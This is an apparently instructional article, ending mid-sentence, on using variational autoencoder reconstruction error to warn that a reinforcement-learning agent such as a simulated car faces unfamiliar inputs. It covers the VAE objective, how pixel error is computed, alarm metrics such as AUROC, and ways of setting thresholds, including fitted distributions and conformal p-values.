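# Variational autoencoder reconstruction error as a signal that a reinforcement-learning agent faces an unfamiliar situation

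## Why a trained agent needs a warning of unfamiliar situations

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs the image from that code. One trained only on images from a machine's normal operation can be used to detect novelty. The difference between a new camera image and its reconstruction is called the reconstruction error, and a large error suggests that the machine has met something its training did not cover. This is one of many techniques for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the search for inputs unlike a model's training data. It has a particular use in reinforcement learning, where a controller learns by trial and error and then acts in the world on whatever input its sensors provide.

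### Learning by trial and error

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, define the subject as learning what to do to maximise a numerical reward. The learner, or agent, may be a game-playing program, a robot controller or a driving system. At each time step it receives an observation, picks an action and then receives a reward. Nobody gives the agent the right answer, as a person does for every training example in supervised learning, so it has to try actions to find out which ones bring the most reward over a whole run. An action also changes what happens next, so the consequences of a poor choice may appear much later.

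An agent usually observes only part of the state of the world. OpenAI's *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL*, an introductory tutorial, defines the state as a complete description of the world and an observation as a partial one. For a camera, the observation is a grid of pixel values, and a child hidden behind a parked van is part of the state but does not appear in the image. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights until its actions earn a high total reward.

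The training distribution is the set of observations an agent encounters during training, together with how often each kind occurs. A car trained only on dry roads in daylight has seen no snow, so a snowy street is out-of-distribution for it. Many agents train in what Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes as a closed world, on the assumption that the deployment environment will match the training environment. This assumption holds for chess but cannot hold for public roads.

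The boundary of the training distribution is hard to draw for an agent. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a picture of anything else is plainly outside. An agent has no such list, and its actions affect what it observes next, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Some researchers therefore define unfamiliarity by how the world responds to actions, and *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several such definitions. Basic reconstruction error instead works on one image at a time.

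### An action for every image

A policy network has no output to indicate that an image is unfamiliar. Suppose an agent can brake, hold speed or accelerate. For each image, the network computes a score for each action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 0 and −1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. An unfamiliar image, such as static or a cow, also produces three scores and probabilities that add up to one, and the agent still draws an action from them.

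For continuous actions such as steering angles, the network outputs a mean action $\mu(o)$ for the observation $o$, and the agent adds random noise with spread $\sigma$. In OpenAI's implementations of three common algorithms, $\sigma$ is a separate parameter that does not depend on the observation. The spread is therefore the same on a strange image as on a familiar one, so it cannot signal an unfamiliar situation either.

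With discrete actions there is at least a candidate for a sign of doubt: the probabilities could come out nearly equal. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed why one should not count on it. Their subject is classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger factor $\alpha$. Beyond some point $\alpha x$ stays inside a single region, where the score of class $k$ is

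$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k .$$

The gap between the highest score and each of the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the top softmax probability approaches 1. Under a mild condition on the weights, this happens in almost every direction.

Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem has less force for real images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Their measurements on ordinary images are more useful evidence here. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its top probability averaged 0.949 on test photographs of those ten kinds, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, which it could not label correctly, and 0.825 on blurred random noise. Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar images, but still too high for a designer to recognise as doubt.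 These figures come from classifiers, and a policy trained on rewards may behave somewhat differently, although the output layer is the same.

*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) partly fixes this overconfidence by adding an extra output class that dominates far from the training data, and proves that confidence in the original classes then cannot grow without bound. The proof concerns inputs far from the training data, but a street with a vending machine standing in it shares most of its pixels with the same street on an ordinary day, so the guarantee may help little there.

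Trained policies often do not cope well with unfamiliar inputs. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered a set of Atari video games, mostly to make them easier, and tested agents trained on the originals. In ordinary Pong, the computer-controlled opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height reveals the ball's height, and trained agents rely on that cue. One altered version freezes the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent, which should not trouble a human player. Changes of this sort lower the agents' scores, but an agent that has lost its cue still outputs a move at every frame.

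IMPALA, the most robust deep-learning agent in the comparison, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 altered games. Human volunteers who had practiced the originals for 10 to 15 minutes did better on 13 of the altered versions than on the originals. Blüml and colleagues chose games on which most agents had already done badly, so the 15 are not a fair sample. Over a broader set of alterations, IMPALA's average score stayed above that of expert humans. A small change can therefore make a policy fail badly or leave it working, and the policy's output gives little indication of which is happening. Mittag and colleagues call this kind of failure "silent degradation".

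### Redrawing as a test of familiarity

Because the policy's own output gives so little indication of whether a situation is familiar, a designer can use a separate network, an autoencoder, to detect unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder compresses each image into a far smaller code, which cannot represent every possible image. By training on images from normal operation, it learns to encode what they have in common, such as road surface, kerbs, buildings and sky. If an image shows a strange object in the lane, the network may reconstruct an empty lane or a smear, and the difference from the real image is large. The method needs no labels or examples of danger, and it leaves the policy unchanged.

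Mittag and colleagues trace the use of neural autoencoders for this purpose to Sakurada and Yairi in 2014. They say its main weakness is that a capable autoencoder sometimes reconstructs abnormal inputs quite well.

### The driving example

Richter and Roy compared the pixel error with a threshold to detect novelty. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues later also used the error to decide what the agent should do next, in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021).

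Their experiments ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A forward-facing camera, mounted far enough forward that no part of the car showed, captured 20 images a second. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers. They let the simulator's autopilot drive around a town map for one simulated hour, with random turns and no obstacles, and trained a variational autoencoder on the resulting 72,000 images.

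They then set up nine scenes at five places on the same map, each with one stationary obstacle in the car's path: four cars of different colours, a motorcycle, a garbage container, a vending machine, a cash machine and a street sign. A separate module monitored the camera images and, when it detected an emergency, took over throttle, brake and steering for 30 time steps (1.5 seconds) while it searched for actions that would keep the error low. Both detection and response were active in the tests at 20 km/h. The experimenters started the response by hand at 30 km/h, so only the 20 km/h runs tested the detection.

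The simulator's own autopilot drove the car, with collision detection and avoidance switched off, in place of a reinforcement-learning agent trained on empty roads. Without intervention, the autopilot hit the obstacle every time because the experimenters had set it up to do so. Every unfamiliar object in the nine scenes was also an obstacle in the car's path, so the scenes included no harmless novelty, such as a newly painted house or an unusual lorry in the opposite lane.

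### The argument in five premises

Maguire and colleagues reason that if high error marks novelty, then lowering the error should return the agent to situations its policy can handle. They give the example of an aircraft that descends too close to the ground, becomes hard to control in the disturbed air, and recovers by climbing. "It stands to reason", they write. The inference is plausible, but it has more parts than that phrase suggests:

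1. The autoencoder redraws familiar images with low error.
2. The autoencoder redraws unfamiliar images with high error.
3. The policy performs badly on unfamiliar images.
4. Bad performance there causes harm.
5. Actions that lower the error reduce the danger.

Premises 1 and 2 are only about the autoencoder, so anyone with a set of images can test them without an agent. The alarm goes off on an ordinary road if premise 1 is false, and fails to go off in front of an obstacle if premise 2 is false.

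Premise 3 is about the policy, which is a different network from the autoencoder and is trained differently. The Fraunhofer article calls this premise the "everything new is dangerous" assumption and explains why it is too strict. Suppose a robot has learned to stack cubes, and someone replaces one cube with a larger cube or a sphere. A detector that goes by appearance would flag either replacement as new, but the sphere is the only one the robot can't handle.

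Whether bad performance causes harm (premise 4) depends on the agent's task. A policy that drives badly may kill someone, whereas one that plays Pong badly only loses points. Premise 5 is the strongest assumption, and the other four do not imply it. Even if the alarm were always right, the quickest way to silence it could be a bad manoeuvre. A designer who only wants the car to slow down or call for a human when the alarm sounds does not need premise 5.

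### Measuring an alarm

An alarm can go off on a normal image (a false alarm) or fail to go off on an abnormal one (a missed alarm). Suppose five images of an empty road have reconstruction errors of 10, 12, 15, 18 and 26, and four images with an obstacle have errors of 16, 24, 30 and 40. If the alarm goes off for errors above 20, the empty road with error 26 causes one false alarm in five normal images, and the obstacle with error 16 is one missed alarm in four abnormal images. A threshold low enough to catch that obstacle would also cause a false alarm on the empty road with error 18.

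Researchers often want a score that does not depend on the threshold. They usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random abnormal image has a higher error than a random normal one. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5. The example has five images of empty roads and four of obstacles, which make 20 pairs. The obstacle images with errors of 40 and 30 have higher errors than all five empty roads, the one with 24 has a higher error than four, and the one with 16 has a higher error than three. The obstacle image therefore has the higher error in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85.

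A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be a poor alarm, so many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. This is the share of normal images that set off the alarm when the threshold is just low enough to catch at least 95% of the abnormal ones. With only four obstacles, the detector must catch all four to reach 95%, so the threshold has to drop just below 16. The empty roads with errors 18 and 26 then also set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is 40%.

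AUROC is also a fairer way to judge the classifier's own confidence. When Hein and colleagues used the top probability to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers, the AUROC was 0.850, the same as in the toy example. The network's confidence therefore carries information about familiarity, and a separate autoencoder is worth adding only if it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better.

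For a moving agent, the timing of the alarm also matters. Detection delay is the time from the start of an abnormality to the first alarm. If an obstacle comes into view at frame 100 and the error first passes the threshold at frame 112, the delay is 12 frames. At 20 frames a second that is 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 20 km/h covers 3.3 metres. When a detector never goes off, Mittag and colleagues record the last time step of the run as the detection time, so a long average delay may come from late alarms or missing ones.

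Some scores also drift upwards during a normal run. If the abnormality always starts partway through, this drift alone produces a good AUROC. Mittag and colleagues correct for this by comparing each abnormal score with the score from a normal run at the same time step. One of their eight detectors, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had a high AUROC before this correction and 0.539 after it, little better than chance.

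## How a variational autoencoder redraws images and how the pixel error is computed

AUROC, false alarms and detection delay all depend on one number per image, the reconstruction error. Its value depends on how a variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses the image and on the formula that computes the error from the result.

### From image to code and back

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the VAE. A VAE consists of two neural networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector or code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image of the original size.

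An ordinary autoencoder computes one value for each entry of the code. The encoder of a VAE computes two, a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$, which together describe a bell curve of plausible values for entry $j$. The VAE then picks a value from that curve at random:

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_j$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the encoder outputs a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, noise values of 1 and −1 give entries of 1.3 and 1.1. The decoder receives only the resulting vector $z$, not the original image, so it computes every pixel from $z$ and its own weights.

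Training computes how the loss (the quantity it tries to reduce) would change if each weight changed slightly, and a bare random draw has no such derivative. Writing the draw with $\varepsilon_j$ as a separate input makes $z_j$ change smoothly with $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$, so the calculation can run back through the decoder into the encoder. Kingma and Welling found that one random draw per image was enough, as long as each training step averaged over a batch of about 100 images.

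### The training objective

For each image $I$, training lowers the loss

$$L(I) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(I \mid z)\big] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid I)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big).$$

The part with the logarithm is the reconstruction term. The decoder's output defines a probability density $p(I \mid z)$ over images, which is highest at the redrawn image and falls with distance from it. $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over the random codes that the encoder may produce for this image. The reconstruction term gets lower as the redrawn images get closer to the real one.

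$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the encoder's bell curves for this image, written $q(z \mid I)$, with the standard normal distribution. For bell curves it has an exact formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

An entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 contributes nothing to the sum. If the encoder gives those values for every image, the entry is pure noise and useless to the decoder. An entry with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 contributes about 2.3. To pass on information about an image, the encoder has to move the means apart or shrink the noise, and both raise the divergence. Training therefore leaves out details that would lower the reconstruction term by less than they raise the divergence.

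The noise also forces neighbouring codes to stand for similar images, because the decoder receives a slightly different code each time it redraws the same image. *How do Mixture Density RNNs Predict the Future?* (2019), which uses a VAE on video-game frames, describes the result, in which similar inputs get nearby codes and a small change to a code makes a meaningful change in the image.

### Why the code has to be narrow

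If the code had as many entries as the image has numbers, and no noise were added, the network could copy its input. It would then redraw a cow or a vending machine as accurately as an empty road, and the error would not show whether an image was familiar.

The encoder compresses the 12,288 numbers of a camera image into a code of 32, or one for every 384. This can only work if most of the image is predictable from a few facts about it. If the training images all show the same straight road, and only the car's sideways position and the brightness of the daylight vary, two numbers are enough to describe each image. The decoder's weights hold everything that stays the same, such as the line of the kerb and the grey of the asphalt. If a vending machine then appears on the road, no values of those two numbers will make the decoder draw it.

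Kent (2021) describes a similar thought experiment in *DOODLER*, an undergraduate thesis on this detection method, using a VAE trained on photographs of dogs. Its code might describe fur length, posture and ear size. A photograph of an airplane has no sensible value for any of these, so the decoder would draw some strange dog, with a large error. Kent warns that people would probably find the entries of a real code impossible to interpret, but the argument requires only that the code was fitted to one kind of image and has little room for anything else.

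The noise, as well as the number of entries, limits how much information the code can carry. Without noise, a single number with unlimited decimal places could in principle index thousands of training images, and a large enough decoder could store them all and look them up without learning anything about roads in general. The noise makes this impractical because the decoder can't distinguish two codes that differ by less than the noise. In Kingma and Welling's experiments on handwritten digits and faces, adding superfluous entries to the code did not cause overfitting (fitting the training images at the expense of new ones), which they attribute to the regularising effect of the objective.

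### The network in the driving example

Maguire and colleagues took their autoencoder's architecture from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who built it in *World Models* for agents that play a car-racing game and a shooting game based on *Doom*. The encoder has four convolutional layers. Each one slides small filters over its input to pick up local patterns such as edges, moving them two positions at a time, which roughly halves the width and height. After four layers, only a few cells remain in each direction, and the encoder computes the means and standard deviations from these. The decoder's four deconvolutional layers then enlarge the grid back to 64 by 64 pixels.

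Ha and Schmidhuber used a code of 32 entries for the racing game and 64 for the shooting game. The racing version has 4,348,547 adjustable parameters. Their loss was the divergence plus the squared difference between the input and the redrawn image. They trained for one epoch, or one pass through the images from 10,000 runs of an agent that acted at random.

The driving example used much less varied data and repeated it far more. Maguire and colleagues passed their 72,000 images through the network 182 times in batches of 32, or about 410,000 updates of the weights. Most images were near copies of the ones before and after, because at 20 frames a second a car travelling at 20 km/h moves about 28 centimetres between frames. The training should therefore produce low errors on the streets of that one map, but it gives much less reason to expect them on an ordinary street elsewhere.

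### The mean-squared pixel error

Once training is over, the network's weights stay fixed and its only job is to redraw each new camera image. Maguire and colleagues define the error as

$$e = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\left(I_k - \hat{I}_k\right)^2,$$

where $I_k$ is an intensity in the real image and $\hat{I}_k$ the intensity at the same place in the redrawn one. The sum runs over every pixel and all three colour channels, so $P$ is 12,288. Squaring keeps positive and negative differences from cancelling, and makes one large difference count for more than several small ones. A pixel that is wrong by 20 levels adds as much as four pixels that are wrong by 10.

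This formula is closely related to the reconstruction term. Assume that each real intensity is normally distributed around the decoder's output, with the same fixed variance $s^2$ everywhere. The density of the whole image is the product of the densities of its 12,288 intensities, and taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log p(I \mid z) = \sum_{k=1}^{P}\left[\frac{(I_k - \hat{I}_k)^2}{2s^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)\right] = \frac{P}{2s^2}\,e + \frac{P}{2}\log(2\pi s^2)$$

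The last part is the same for every image, and the factor in front of $e$ is constant, so ranking images by pixel error is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are under the decoder, given their codes.

Using one fixed variance for all pixels is a substantial assumption. It means that a difference of 20 levels counts the same on tree leaves, which are hard to redraw exactly, as on a blank wall, which is easy. In Kingma and Welling's general version of this decoder, the network outputs a variance as well as a mean, so it can learn to allow larger deviations in some pixels than in others.

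The value of $s^2$ also sets the balance between redrawing and compression during training. Multiplying the loss by $2s^2/P$ and dropping the constant leaves the average pixel error plus $2s^2/P$ times the divergence, so a smaller $s^2$ gives accurate redrawing more weight relative to a simple code. A designer who adds the squared error and the divergence without weights inadvertently sets this balance by choosing the intensity scale. Squared differences are 65,025 times as large on a scale from 0 to 255 as on a scale from 0 to 1, so the divergence would have little effect on the larger scale.

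The pixel error differs from the full training loss because it leaves out the divergence. Suppose an odd image receives a code far from those of ordinary roads, and the decoder happens to redraw it accurately. The divergence would raise the full loss, but the pixel error would be low. Kingma and Welling prove that the negative of the full loss is a lower bound on $\log p(I)$, the log-density that the model gives to the image. The pixel error relates only to $\log p(I \mid z)$, the log-density of the image given its code, so it measures how well the decoder redraws the image but not how unusual the code is.

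### Different errors for the same image

The full loss averages over all the random codes for an image, but a detector that draws one code estimates that average from a single sample. If it processes the same image again, it draws different noise and gets a different error.

For example, suppose a pixel's true intensity is 100, and the decoder computes it as $60 + 30z$, where $z$ is a code entry with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 0.1. At the mean, the decoder outputs 96 and the squared error is 16. If the noise pushes $z$ up to 1.3, the output is 99 and the squared error is 1. If it pushes $z$ down to 1.1, the output is 93 and the squared error is 49. Over many draws the squared error averages 25, so in this example the noise also raises the average error above its value at the mean. Averaging over a whole image smooths out only some of the fluctuation, because one code entry usually shifts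 many pixels together.

Maguire and colleagues say the errors vary on an obstacle-free road partly because of this sampling and partly because no reconstruction is perfect, but they do not report how much each contributes. Running the encoder and decoder repeatedly on one stored image would separate the two, because only the sampling could then make the error vary.

A designer can remove the fluctuation by decoding the mean $\mu$ without drawing any noise. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (2019) used the mean as the code in the same racing game and found that the agent scored better without the noise. The change was meant to give the policy a cleaner input, but it also makes the reconstruction error repeatable. Another option is to draw several samples for each camera image and use them together, as Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) do in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled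 Cyber-Physical Systems* to make the detector more robust. This keeps the randomness but reduces its influence on any one decision, and it requires more computation per frame.

### Area and contrast

In this example, the image is 64 by 64 pixels with intensities from 0 to 255, and the decoder redraws everything perfectly except an obstacle. The obstacle adds to the pixel error the square of the difference between its original and redrawn intensity, multiplied by the share of the image it covers.

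| Fault in the redrawn image | Share of the image | Squared difference | Added to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing object of 8 × 8 pixels, 50 levels off in every channel | 1.56% | 2,500 | 39.1 |
| Missing object of 3 × 3 pixels, 50 levels off in every channel | 0.22% | 2,500 | 5.5 |
| Missing object of 8 × 8 pixels, 10 levels off in every channel | 1.56% | 100 | 1.6 |
| Whole frame 6 levels too bright or too dark | 100% | 36 | 36.0 |

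A brightness difference of 6 levels in 255 across the whole image is hard to see, yet it adds almost as much to the pixel error as an object that covers an eighth of the image's width and height. A smaller object, such as a child further down the road, adds less than a sixth as much as the brightness difference. A grey car against a grey road adds even less, though a collision with it would be just as severe. An object twice as far away covers a quarter of the area, so it adds only about a quarter as much error. This makes the error smallest when the agent has the most room to brake.

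The formula therefore accounts for area and contrast but not importance. Averaging also discards the location of the error. Kent also keeps the individual pixel errors and uses them to mark the parts of an image that are likely to be unfamiliar. This would at least distinguish a compact object from a slight change in lighting.

The same weighting applies during training, because the network learns by reducing squared differences. Ha and Schmidhuber report that in their shooting game, the VAE reproduced the detailed brick patterns on the side walls, which do not affect play, but sometimes drew the wrong number of monsters. The agent still survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, when 750 counted as solving the task, so a visible fault in the redrawn image does not have to involve anything the agent needs. In their racing game, the VAE failed to reproduce road tiles, which matter because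 the agent earns its reward by visiting them. Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the VAE together with a model that predicts rewards, so that it focuses on the parts of the image relevant to the task, but add that it might then need retraining for every new task.

The worked figures are hard to apply directly to the driving example because Maguire and colleagues do not state their intensity scale. Their errors centre on about 26 on one stretch of road without an obstacle. A mean of squared differences can't exceed 1 if intensities run from 0 to 1, so the published formula must use a different scale. If intensities run from 0 to 255, an error of 26 corresponds to a typical difference of about 5 levels. A sum of squared differences on the 0-to-1 scale could also come to 26, which would correspond to about 12 of those levels, but the paper describes a mean.

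These figures assume a scale of 0 to 255. In the curve that Maguire and colleagues fitted to the normal errors on this stretch, about 90% fall between 22 and 31. If the error starts at 26, the high-contrast 8 by 8 object would raise it to about 65, far outside this range. The 3 by 3 object would raise it to between 31 and 32, which an empty road sometimes reaches. The brightness fault would raise it to 62, close to the error from the 8 by 8 object.

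### Whether familiar images come out well

The alarm relies on the autoencoder redrawing familiar images with low error. The nominal data therefore have to cover every kind of scene in which the designer does not want an alarm. For a car, that means the streets it will use, the range of daylight, weather and traffic, and the ways the camera may tilt or get dirty. For example, one code entry can represent brightness if the training images include bright and dark days. If all the images come from the same hour of the day, the decoder may be unable to draw a darker frame, and an ordinary evening could produce the 36 points in the table.

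The nominal data should also match the conditions the policy has learned to handle. If the policy was trained in rain but the autoencoder was trained only on images of dry roads, rain causes false alarms. It is more dangerous if only the autoencoder was trained on snow, because it may then give no warning when the policy is first used in snow. Kent therefore trains the autoencoder on the same data as the model it protects. Cai and Koutsoukos used heavier simulated rain as the unfamiliar condition in their braking experiment because it distorted their distance estimates, but those images would be nominal for a system trained in such rain.

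It is harder to match the autoencoder's training images to what a learning agent will see, because what the agent sees depends on how well it acts. Ha and Schmidhuber could gather enough images with random actions because their games were simple. They point out that in harder environments an agent reaches some parts of the world only after it has learned to navigate, so they propose alternating between training and collecting new observations. An autoencoder trained only on the early runs could have a high pixel error on images from later, more skilful runs, which would make those images appear unfamiliar.

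The network may also redraw a scene badly when that scene is rare in the training data, because training reduces the average loss and a rare scene has little effect on it. Suppose a short tunnel accounts for 72 of the 72,000 training images, or 3.6 seconds of driving. Lowering the error by 100 on those images lowers the average by 0.1, the same as lowering the error by 0.1 on every image. The network may well use its limited code for the ordinary streets and redraw the tunnel badly, although driving through it is normal. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that an unusual score can mean either that the image is out-of-distribution or that it is a rare example from the training distribution.

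Fine detail raises the error even in common scenes. A pixel in a tree's foliage might be dark (0) half the time and light (200) the other half, in a pattern too irregular for the code to record. If the decoder always draws it dark, the squared error averages 20,000. If it always draws the midpoint of 100, the squared error is 10,000. A VAE trained on squared error therefore tends to blur gravel, leaves and sharp edges of uncertain position. Foliage that covers a quarter of the frame and differs from its blurred version by a typical 10 levels adds 25 to the error on every normal drive past it.

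Regular textures don't necessarily cause this problem. The bricks in Ha and Schmidhuber's shooting game came out well, presumably because they repeat and the decoder's weights could store the pattern. The problem comes from detail that varies from image to image and takes too much information to encode.

Kent's tests support the same conclusion, though less directly. He trained a separate VAE on each of several image collections and measured how well the pixel error distinguished that collection from the others. When the VAE had trained on simple images, such as handwritten characters or small grey pictures of clothing, the AUROC was between 0.96 and 1.00. It was between 0.71 and 0.88 after training on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of a hundred kinds of object, and between 0.60 and 0.75 after training on celebrity faces. House numbers were an exception among the colour photographs,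 with an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. They mostly show plain digits on flat backgrounds, which would fit the texture explanation. However, the AUROC can't show whether texture is the cause, because it also drops when the VAE redraws unfamiliar images too well.

The driving example offers more direct evidence about familiar images, but the evidence is mixed. Maguire and colleagues show the distribution of normal errors for only one stretch of road, where the errors stay within a fairly narrow band. But the network had trained on that same map, and the description of the training drive mentions no change of light or weather, so this is close to the easiest possible test. Even there, the normal error depended on the place. Maguire and colleagues chose the alarm threshold separately for each scene after looking at its normal errors, and their values run from 29 at one location to 38 at two others.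 They don't explain the difference, which could come from texture, the shape of the road or how often the training drive passed by. An error of 35 would therefore set off the alarm at the first location but not at the other two, even with no obstacle at any of them.

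## Turning the error into an alarm

A reconstruction error of 35 is high or low only relative to the errors that the same autoencoder makes on normal images. The designer therefore records errors during normal driving and uses them to set a threshold. The designer can pick a value from the observed range, fit a probability distribution and take a high percentile, or rank each new error among the recorded ones. The recorded errors should come from images that the autoencoder did not train on, because errors on training images tend to be lower and a threshold based on them would cause too many false alarms.

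### The observed range

Maguire and colleagues picked each scene's threshold from the range of its normal errors, without giving a formula.

One option is to set the threshold at the highest error seen in normal driving, but this value depends on how long the recording lasted. Suppose the car takes 18 seconds to drive down a street, which gives 360 errors at 20 frames a second. If later normal errors come from the same distribution, each has a 1 in 361 chance of exceeding all 360, or about one false alarm every 18 seconds. A longer recording gives a higher threshold and fewer false alarms, although a single corrupted frame in it could push the threshold far too high.

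### A fitted distribution

The curve that Maguire and colleagues fitted to the normal errors from the first scene's road is a Burr type III distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities with a long upper tail. The share of normal errors below $e$ is

$$F(e) = \left[1 + \left(\frac{e-a}{b}\right)^{-c}\right]^{-d},$$

with shape parameters $c = 16.926$ and $d = 1.115$, location $a = -0.103$ and scale $b = 25.985$. Setting $F(e)$ to 0.995 gives $(e-a)/b = 1.376$, so the threshold is $25.985 \times 1.376 - 0.103 = 35.65$.

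A 99.5% limit means that one normal frame in 200 exceeds it. The camera takes 20 images a second, so this happens about every 10 seconds. The experiments in this scene used a slightly lower threshold of 35, and by the fitted curve, normal frames exceed that about every 7 seconds. These are averages, and the high errors may come in clusters.

Raising the limit to 99.99% gives a threshold of about 45 and one error above it every 500 seconds. But few if any of the recorded errors will be that high, so the threshold depends on the shape of the chosen curve in a range with almost no data to check it. Another family of curves could fit most of the errors equally well and give a different threshold.

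### Extrapolating the error

At each time step, Maguire and colleagues fit a parabola to the last 15 reconstruction errors and extend it 7 steps into the future. The alarm goes off if the last 3 extrapolated values all exceed the threshold. A steadily rising error can therefore cause an alarm before it reaches the threshold.

Fitting more past errors smooths out noise but makes the curve slower to follow a sudden rise. Extrapolating further gives an earlier warning, but the forecast is less reliable. Requiring more of the extrapolated values to exceed the threshold makes the rule stricter, and Maguire and colleagues suggest doing this to compensate for a longer forecast.

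Requiring three extrapolated values to exceed the threshold is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the values lie on the same parabola and tend to exceed the threshold together. Suppose 14 errors in a row are 26 and the newest is 34. The least-squares parabola then gives 36.3, 38.0 and 39.8 for the last three extrapolated steps. All three exceed the threshold of 35, so the alarm goes off, although no actual error has reached 35.

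If the noise in each frame is independent, the values extrapolated 5 to 7 steps ahead have a standard deviation 2.1 to 2.9 times that of a single error. On the first scene's road, the extrapolation rule would then raise an alarm on several percent of normal frames, more often than the plain threshold does. The real errors may vary more smoothly, which would make false alarms less frequent. Maguire and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for either rule, so it is unclear whether extrapolation raised or lowered it.

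Extrapolating seven steps ahead does offer an extra 0.35 seconds, in which a car at 20 km/h covers 1.9 metres. The alarms came on average about 8 metres before the obstacle, or 1.4 seconds at that speed, which Maguire and colleagues say was sometimes too late to avoid a collision.

### Moving between places

The thresholds range from 29 to 38 depending on the scene, so anyone using the method on a moving car has to decide which one to apply. If the car used a threshold of 29 on the first scene's road, 14% of normal frames would exceed it according to the fitted curve, or nearly three a second. A threshold of 38 everywhere would avoid this, but where 29 is enough, an obstacle would have to raise the error by 9 more points to trigger the alarm. That equals about 15 more pixels wrong by 50 levels on an intensity scale of 0 to 255.

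A car that knows its position could look up a threshold for each street. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, similarly varies its thresholds with the time step or the stage of the task, because scores change during successful runs too. This works when every run goes through similar stages. A lookup by street works only where someone has already recorded normal errors, so the car would have no threshold on a new street, where it might need the alarm most.

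The car could instead compare each error with those of the past minute. This would adjust the alarm to the street, but also to slowly thickening fog, which it could then miss. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, describe the same problem in detectors that keep adding new observations to their reference set. After a change, the abnormal observations enter the set and make later ones look ordinary.

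### Ranking against held-out errors

Conformal prediction avoids having to choose a curve. The designer sets aside $n$ normal images as a calibration set and computes their errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$. A new image with error $e$ then gets the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : e_i \ge e\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration errors at least as high as the new one. A small p-value means that few normal images have such a high error. If the calibration errors are 10, 12, 15, 18 and 26, a new error of 24 gets a p-value of 2/6, and an error of 40 gets 1/6.

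The method assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks (ignoring ties), so the chance of a p-value at or below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$, whatever the distribution of the errors. The p-value cannot be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so an alarm at the 1% level needs at least 99 calibration images.

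Cai and Koutsoukos leave out both 1s in the formula. With thousands of calibration images, this hardly changes most p-values, but an error larger than every calibration error gets a p-value of exactly zero. A p-value of zero is a problem when a detector multiplies evidence from several p-values, as theirs does.

### Combining evidence within and across frames

For every camera image, Cai and Koutsoukos draw $N$ random codes, decode each into a redrawn image and compute that image's p-value. They combine the p-values with a martingale, which behaves like a gambler's capital in a fair game. The capital starts at 1, and each p-value multiplies it by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$, where $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed,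 the average factor is 1. The probability that the capital ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, so a very large value is strong evidence that the image is abnormal. Cai and Koutsoukos average the capital over all values of $\epsilon$ to avoid picking one.

They argue that the $N$ p-values are independent and uniform for a normal image. This is doubtful, because all $N$ redrawn images are compared with the same camera image. Suppose a normal image is harder to redraw than 95% of the calibration images, and the random codes make little difference to its error. Ten draws then give ten p-values near 0.05, and the averaged capital is about 2,100. If the p-values were independent and uniform, the capital would get that high less than once in 2,000 tries, but one normal image in 20 is that hard to redraw.

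A second stage carries evidence from frame to frame. It keeps a running total,

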